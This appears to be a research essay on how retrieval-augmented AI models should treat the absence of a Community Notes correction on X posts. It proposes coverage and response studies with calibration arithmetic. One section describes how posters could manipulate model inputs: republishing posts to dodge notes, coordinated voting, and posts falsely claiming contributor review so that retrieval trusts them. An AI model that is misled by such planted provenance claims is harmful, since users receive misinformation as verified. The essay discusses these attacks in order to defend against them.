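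A cruder method is to rank documents by source type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed weight, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.40 for user-generated content. In a test with ten medical queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of planted, misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%. Such a weight can move a social media post below a journal article, but it can't help a model choose between two social media posts.

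Agreement between documents is another signal. *CrEst*, a method by Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), scores each retrieved document by how closely it resembles the others. It made answers more accurate in most of their tests, but they warn that it can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, though it may be much more common in the first hours of a rumour, when most of the documents a search finds could be repeating the rumour.

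Developers can also restrict where the model looks. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the answers from open web search and 6% of those from a curated archive, although they checked the archive's articles only for being out of date. The service answered the question 91.5% of the time with web search and 48.5% with the archive. When the archive had too little material, the model usually said so, which is the right way to handle a gap in an incomplete source.

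The same study found it hard to steer a model towards good sources with instructions alone. Adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants the model to check uncorrected posts against reliable evidence should probably have the software search trusted sites directly.

### If models reward silence

People who spread false claims already have a reason to keep notes off their posts, and models could strengthen it. Suppose a displayed note lowers a model's estimate that a claim is true from 50% to 18%. If the model ignores the absence of a note, preventing the note keeps the estimate 32 points higher. If the model uses the measured ratio, the difference is 33 points, because the estimate also rises to 51.4% when there is no note. If the model doubles the odds by default, the difference is 49 points. Using the measured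 ratio therefore adds almost nothing to the poster's incentive, while doubling the odds increases it by about half. Models could remove the incentive they create only by ignoring displayed notes too, and those are much too informative to ignore.

Posters could avoid notes by spreading a claim over many posts that few people read, or by deleting a post and republishing it whenever someone proposes a note. A model that takes popularity and age into account would treat a missing note as weak evidence of accuracy in either case. Organised voting against a note, like the campaign over the Kennedy post, is harder to account for. It could remove notes from a few important posts without much changing the platform's average coverage, so the measured ratio would be too high for those posts. The withheld note would still be in X's public data, which is another reason to look there for leads.

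A post could also falsely claim that Community Notes contributors had reviewed it and found no errors. Kawada and Kellis show that a model can't reliably tell where a message came from if it has only text that an outsider could have written. The retrieval software should therefore supply the platform, the dates and the note's status separately, in a form that the post's author can't alter. Systems that weight documents by source type have the same weakness, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that a false label would let a misleading document avoid their penalty.

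### Answering "no one has corrected it"

A user may insist that a post must be true because nobody has corrected it. The model shouldn't dismiss this as a fallacy, since a missing note can be evidence, but the user is overestimating how strong that evidence is. For the supermarket post, a good reply might be: "There's no correction on this post, but most false posts on X never get one. In one large sample, about 93% of the posts judged false had no correction. The company's statement lists 12 closures, not 200."

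If the website has no correction system, or the model can't tell whether its copy of the post would include a note, the model should say so instead of quoting a figure for X. If it finds no independent evidence, it should call the claim unconfirmed and not treat the missing note as a substitute for that evidence.

The model should also link to its evidence so that the user can check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that an assistant may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the supporting evidence in the same answer, and that a citation doesn't guarantee the source supports the claim. It cites research recommending lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what independent sources say about it. Grok often makes this difficult. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports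 or searches.

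## How the weighting could be tested

The best estimate of how much evidence a missing note provides about a post's accuracy comes from posts that X users had already questioned, with Grok judging them. Nobody appears to have measured how much a missing note changes a model's estimate of a post's accuracy. Two proposed studies could provide both figures. A coverage study would measure how often true and false posts get notes. A response study would show models the same posts with and without notes, then compare the change in their answers with the change that the coverage study's results justify.

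### The coverage study

The coverage study needs a sample of posts chosen without regard to whether they have notes. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) offers a design to copy. In October 2025, its researchers searched six platforms for about 100 keywords per language, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and collected about 3.3 million posts. They drew 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, and professional fact-checkers judged them. The project measured how common misinformation was, but the same method could show how often platforms correct it.

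Misinformation made up 10.6% of the posts from X, or about 8% when the total includes posts the checkers classed as abusive or borderline. To find 500 false posts, checkers would therefore have to judge roughly 6,200 posts from X, plus any they discard as irrelevant.

Suppose that 35 of the 500 false posts have a displayed note, so that coverage is 7%. The usual 95% interval is:

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 500) = 0.07 ± 0.022

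The Wilson interval for coverage, which suits moderate samples, would then run from 5.1% to 9.6%. The same 6,200 posts would include about 1,650 credible ones, so the interval around a false-flag rate of 1.6% would run from 1.1% to 2.3%.

This is precise enough for a model to use. With a false-flag rate of 1.6%, the absence of a note would raise the probability that a claim is accurate from 50% to 50.9% if coverage were 5%, and to 52.0% if it were 9%.

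The true uncertainty would be larger, because checkers make mistakes and the keywords influence which posts they see. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano et al., 2026) studied both problems in data from the project's first round. With only sampling error included, the estimated share of posts on X containing misinformation ranged from 7.3% to 10.4%. Including checkers' mistakes and the choice of keywords widened the range to 6.6–13.6%, mostly because of the keywords. A random sample from each platform would avoid the keyword problem, but only LinkedIn gave Science Feedback one.

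Estimates by topic would need many more posts. If the 500 false posts fell equally into five topics, a coverage of 7% in one topic would have an interval from about 3% to 14%. Estimates by age are easier to get, because researchers can follow each post and record whether it has a note after an hour, a day, a week and a month. They should save a copy of every post at the start, because some posts in the first round disappeared between the two checkers' readings, and people delete posts more often once a note appears.

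The sample must also reflect how models find posts. Science Feedback weighted its sample by views, so a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. This represents what people see, but a model may retrieve a post that hardly anyone has read, so the coverage study should also sample posts within bands of popularity. For Facebook, Instagram and Threads, researchers would need posts and viewers in the United States, where Meta displays its notes.

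### Why notes and Grok cannot be the answer key

Checkers should judge each post from a copy without its note, its replies or any answer from Grok. Medical researchers take similar precautions when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes incorporation bias, which arises when the test under evaluation is part of the standard used to decide who is ill. If researchers counted a post as false only when it had a displayed note, every false post would have a note by definition. Coverage would be 100%, and a missing note would seem to prove that a post was accurate.

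Notes can also distort the results even if they influence only the checkers. Someone who knows that a post has a note may search harder for an error, which Pavlou and colleagues call diagnostic review bias. Verification bias arises when researchers check some results more often than others. Suppose X displays notes on 70 of 1,000 false posts, and checkers examine all the posts with notes but only a tenth of the rest. They would find 70 false posts with notes and 93 without, and put coverage at 43% instead of 7%.

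Grok's verdicts are independent of most displayed notes, but they contain too many errors to be used as the correct answers in a test. The notes may also share some of these errors, since contributors sometimes cite Grok. And Grok often gives no clear verdict. Wack and Warren classified its verdict as mixed on 20.0% of the posts it answered questions about and counted it as declining on 2.1%. They gave a sample of the mixed cases to Perplexity's model, which could resolve 167 claims and judged 100 of them accurate.

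Leaving out difficult cases usually makes a test look better. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of heart scans in which one measure of accuracy was 0.93 when researchers counted unreadable scans conservatively, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled them in other ways. The coverage study should separately report posts that checkers can't resolve.

Professional fact-checkers disagree too, so two of them should judge each post independently before discussing their differences. Science Feedback could assign a second checker to only a fifth of its posts. The checkers should also judge whether a claim was true when someone posted it, because a note may only report that the situation has changed since then.

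### The response study

In the response study, a model would see several versions of the same post and estimate the probability that its main claim is true. The versions would differ only in what they reveal about notes, just as CROWN-QA's paired questions differ in only one respect.

The best baseline is an X post fetched with software that drops all notes, because the absence of a note is then no evidence of accuracy. Placing the text on a website without a correction system would also work in principle, but a model may trust that website more or less than X, and this difference would look like an effect of the missing note.

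The study would measure changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability. On this scale, the correct change is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the starting probability. The table gives the correct changes if coverage is 7.0% and the false-flag rate is 1.6%.

| Version | Correct change in log-odds | A claim at 50% should move to |
|---|---|---|
| X post, software drops notes (baseline) | 0 | 50% |
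| X post, months old, software keeps notes, none displayed | +0.056 | 51.4% |
| The same, with a statement of coverage and false flags | +0.056 | 51.4% |
| The same, but posted a minute ago | 0 | 50% |
| The same old post, with a displayed note | −1.48 | 19% |
| Invented platform that corrects 90% of false posts and flags no accurate ones, no note | +2.30 | 91% |

The displayed note should say only that contributors found the post misleading. If it included their evidence, a model could reasonably move by more than 1.48.

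The invented platform is a positive control, a case where a large effect should appear. If a model doesn't respond to it, a small response elsewhere doesn't show good judgement. The study also needs a null test, in which the model sees the same version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that includes both kinds of control and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

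For a missing note, reliance error can be defined as:

reliance error = observed change in log-odds − ln(likelihood ratio of silence)

A positive value means over-reliance and a negative one means under-reliance. If a model raises its probability from 50% to 60% because a note is missing, its log-odds rise by 0.405, which gives an over-reliance of 0.349. If its probability doesn't change, its under-reliance is 0.056.

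Economists often use a ratio instead. In a model that Grether published in 1980, set out in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), a person's new log-odds are:

α × ln(likelihood ratio) + β × previous log-odds

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has α and β equal to 1. An α below 1 means the person reacts too little to the evidence, and an α above 1 means they react too much. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated an α of about 2.2 and a β of about 0.7, so its participants gave new evidence too much weight and their earlier beliefs too little.

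This ratio works well for displayed notes but badly for missing ones. The model that moved from 50% to 60% would have an α of about 7, because the correct change is so close to zero. When retrieval drops every note, the correct change is exactly zero and α is undefined. The difference is defined in both cases and doesn't depend on how a model weighs its earlier beliefs, since those are the same in both versions of the post.

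### How many posts the response study needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference in a paired comparison. In its simplest form it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

Suppose that the difference between a model's two answers about a post has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To detect a shift of 1.4 points, the study needs 7.85 × (10 / 1.4)², or about 400 pairs. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. A model that doubled the odds would shift by 16.7 points, which the study could detect with fewer than ten pairs.

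With 400 pairs, the estimated shift would have a margin of error of about one point either way. A model that responded correctly, with a shift of 1.4 points, would have an interval from about 0.4 to 2.4, which would show that it responds to the missing note and that any over-reliance is small.

The calculation also assumes that the model rates each claim near 50%. For a claim rated at 10%, the correct shift is only half a point. Researchers could ask the model about many claims in advance and keep those it rates between 30% and 70%. They should then collect fresh answers for the study, because the answers used for selection may have fallen in that range by chance.

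Some of the variation comes from models answering the same question differently each time. If this accounted for half the variance, averaging ten answers to each version would cut the number of pairs needed from 400 to about 220. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller. Averaging also helps if a model answers only in multiples of five, provided its answers vary. An answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the study should set limits beforehand, such as 1% and 99%.

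Posts that repeat one claim are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the results look more precise than they are. On one reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The study would need nine times as many posts to make up for a standard error that much larger, so using one post per claim is easier.

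### Whether the question draws attention to the note

A request for a probability may make a model examine details that it would normally ignore. The request shouldn't mention notes, and the versions should be equally long. Zhang and colleagues found that restating facts already in the prompt raised the influence of a source's track record on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Adding irrelevant text also cut the effect of the order of the reports from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

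To check whether asking for a probability draws the model's attention to the note, researchers could ask "Is this true?" in separate conversations and count how often the model answers yes with and without the note. If removing the note raises the model's stated probability by ten points but hardly increases how often it answers yes, the request for a number has probably drawn attention to the note. This test also needs claims the model rates near 50%, because a model that is already confident will give the same answer either way.

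Yes-or-no answers contain less information than probabilities, so a check that uses them needs many pairs to detect a small distortion. If a tenth of the verdicts differed between two versions, the check could reliably detect a shift of about 4.4 percentage points with 400 pairs, but it would need about 4,000 pairs to detect a shift of 1.4 points.

Researchers could also ask the model, in separate conversations, whether the copy would have shown a note if there had been one. The answers would help distinguish mistakes about the source from mistakes in weighing the evidence.

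### Replaying the notes data

The response study measures how models behave, while a historical replay could compare the policies themselves. X's public data includes the history of each note's status, so researchers can work out which notes readers could see at a given moment. They would estimate coverage, false flags and delays from posts before a cutoff date, then apply the four policies to later posts as they stood an hour, a day and a week after posting. The notes data doesn't show which posts were true, so the replay would need the judgements from the coverage study.

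In his replay of X's display decisions, Laprevotte also fixed everything before the cutoff. He added 65 minutes to his method's decision times to allow for X's delays in processing ratings and showing notes. A replay for models needs a similar allowance, because a note that has passed the scoring rule may not be public yet.

The replay could rate each policy by its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, counting an accurate post as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest probability. The main alternative, the log score, gives an infinite penalty for a single forecast of 0% on a claim that turns out to be true.

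The table shows the expected scores for old X posts without a note, assuming that half of all posts are accurate and that Wack and Warren's rates are right.

| Policy | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore silence | 50% | 0.2500 |
| Double the odds by default | 66.7% | 0.2731 |
| Count silence only if coverage exceeds 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| Use the measured ratio | 51.4% | 0.2498 |

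With the same significance level and power as before, about 400 uncorrected posts would be enough to show that doubling the odds is worse than ignoring silence. It would take about 39,000 to show that the measured ratio is better than ignoring silence. No group of fact-checkers is likely to judge that many posts, and a developer would gain almost nothing from the answer. A replay on X also can't compare ignoring silence with counting it only where coverage is high, because the two give identical forecasts on X. To compare them, researchers would need a source with high coverage, such as a regulator's list of recalled products.

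### Threats to the results

A model may have been trained on a post, or on an article that later debunked it. The four policies are formulas, so they don't have this problem, but a replay that takes its starting probabilities from a model could include knowledge from after the cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling models to use only earlier information fails, because they can't reliably tell when they learned something. Searching with a date limit doesn't solve the problem either, since the recorded dates are often wrong.

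Even a page with the right date can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. Its appearance in the results therefore hinted at the outcome. The safest replay would use posts published after the model's training ended and give the model a saved set of documents instead of a live search.

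The response study can rule out memory by using invented claims, because measuring how far an estimate moves doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. With real posts, the estimates of a model that has memorized the debunking may stay near 0% in every version. The model would then appear unaffected by missing notes, even if their absence strongly affected its estimates for unfamiliar claims. Researchers could use both kinds of post and compare the results.

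Famous posts are a problem for both studies. If researchers find false posts through published fact-checks, they will mostly find ones that many people saw and that contributors could easily correct. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine as spectrum bias. In one review, scans for ruptured breast implants appeared 14 times as accurate in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without them. Working backward from later news coverage has a similar effect, because researchers will miss the falsehoods that nobody wrote about.

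Coverage may also change after the test, for example if X alters its scoring rule or more AI programs write notes. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the coverage study, as Science Feedback repeated its survey after about six months. Two rounds of 500 false posts each would almost certainly detect a rise in coverage from 7% to 14%. They would probably miss a rise from 7% to 10%, but that is too small to make much difference to a model's weighting.

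Even with better data, a replay couldn't show how people would change their posts once they knew how models treat a missing note.

### Results that would favour each policy

Ignoring silence would be the best choice if the coverage study found ratios close to 1 on every platform and models overreacted to missing notes. A model that moved from 50% to 60% on an old X post would be 8.6 points too high, while one that ignored the missing note would be only 1.4 points too low. The case for ignoring silence would be stronger if models overreacted even when the prompt stated the coverage.

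Doubling the odds by default would be right only if coverage were about 50%, there were almost no false flags, and few of the pages that models retrieve lacked a correction system. Coverage has been less than half that in every sample so far.

Treating silence as evidence of accuracy only where coverage is high would make sense if coverage were well above 50% on some platforms or topics and near zero on the rest. Models would also have to distinguish the two cases, changing their estimates by about 2.30 on the invented platform and hardly at all on X.

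The measured ratio would have a clear advantage if some platforms' coverage lay between these extremes. If a platform corrected 40% of false posts and flagged no accurate ones, the absence of a correction would raise the probability that a claim is accurate from 50% to 62.5%, while a rule with a threshold of 50% would leave it unchanged. About 470 uncorrected posts would be enough to show the difference in Brier scores.
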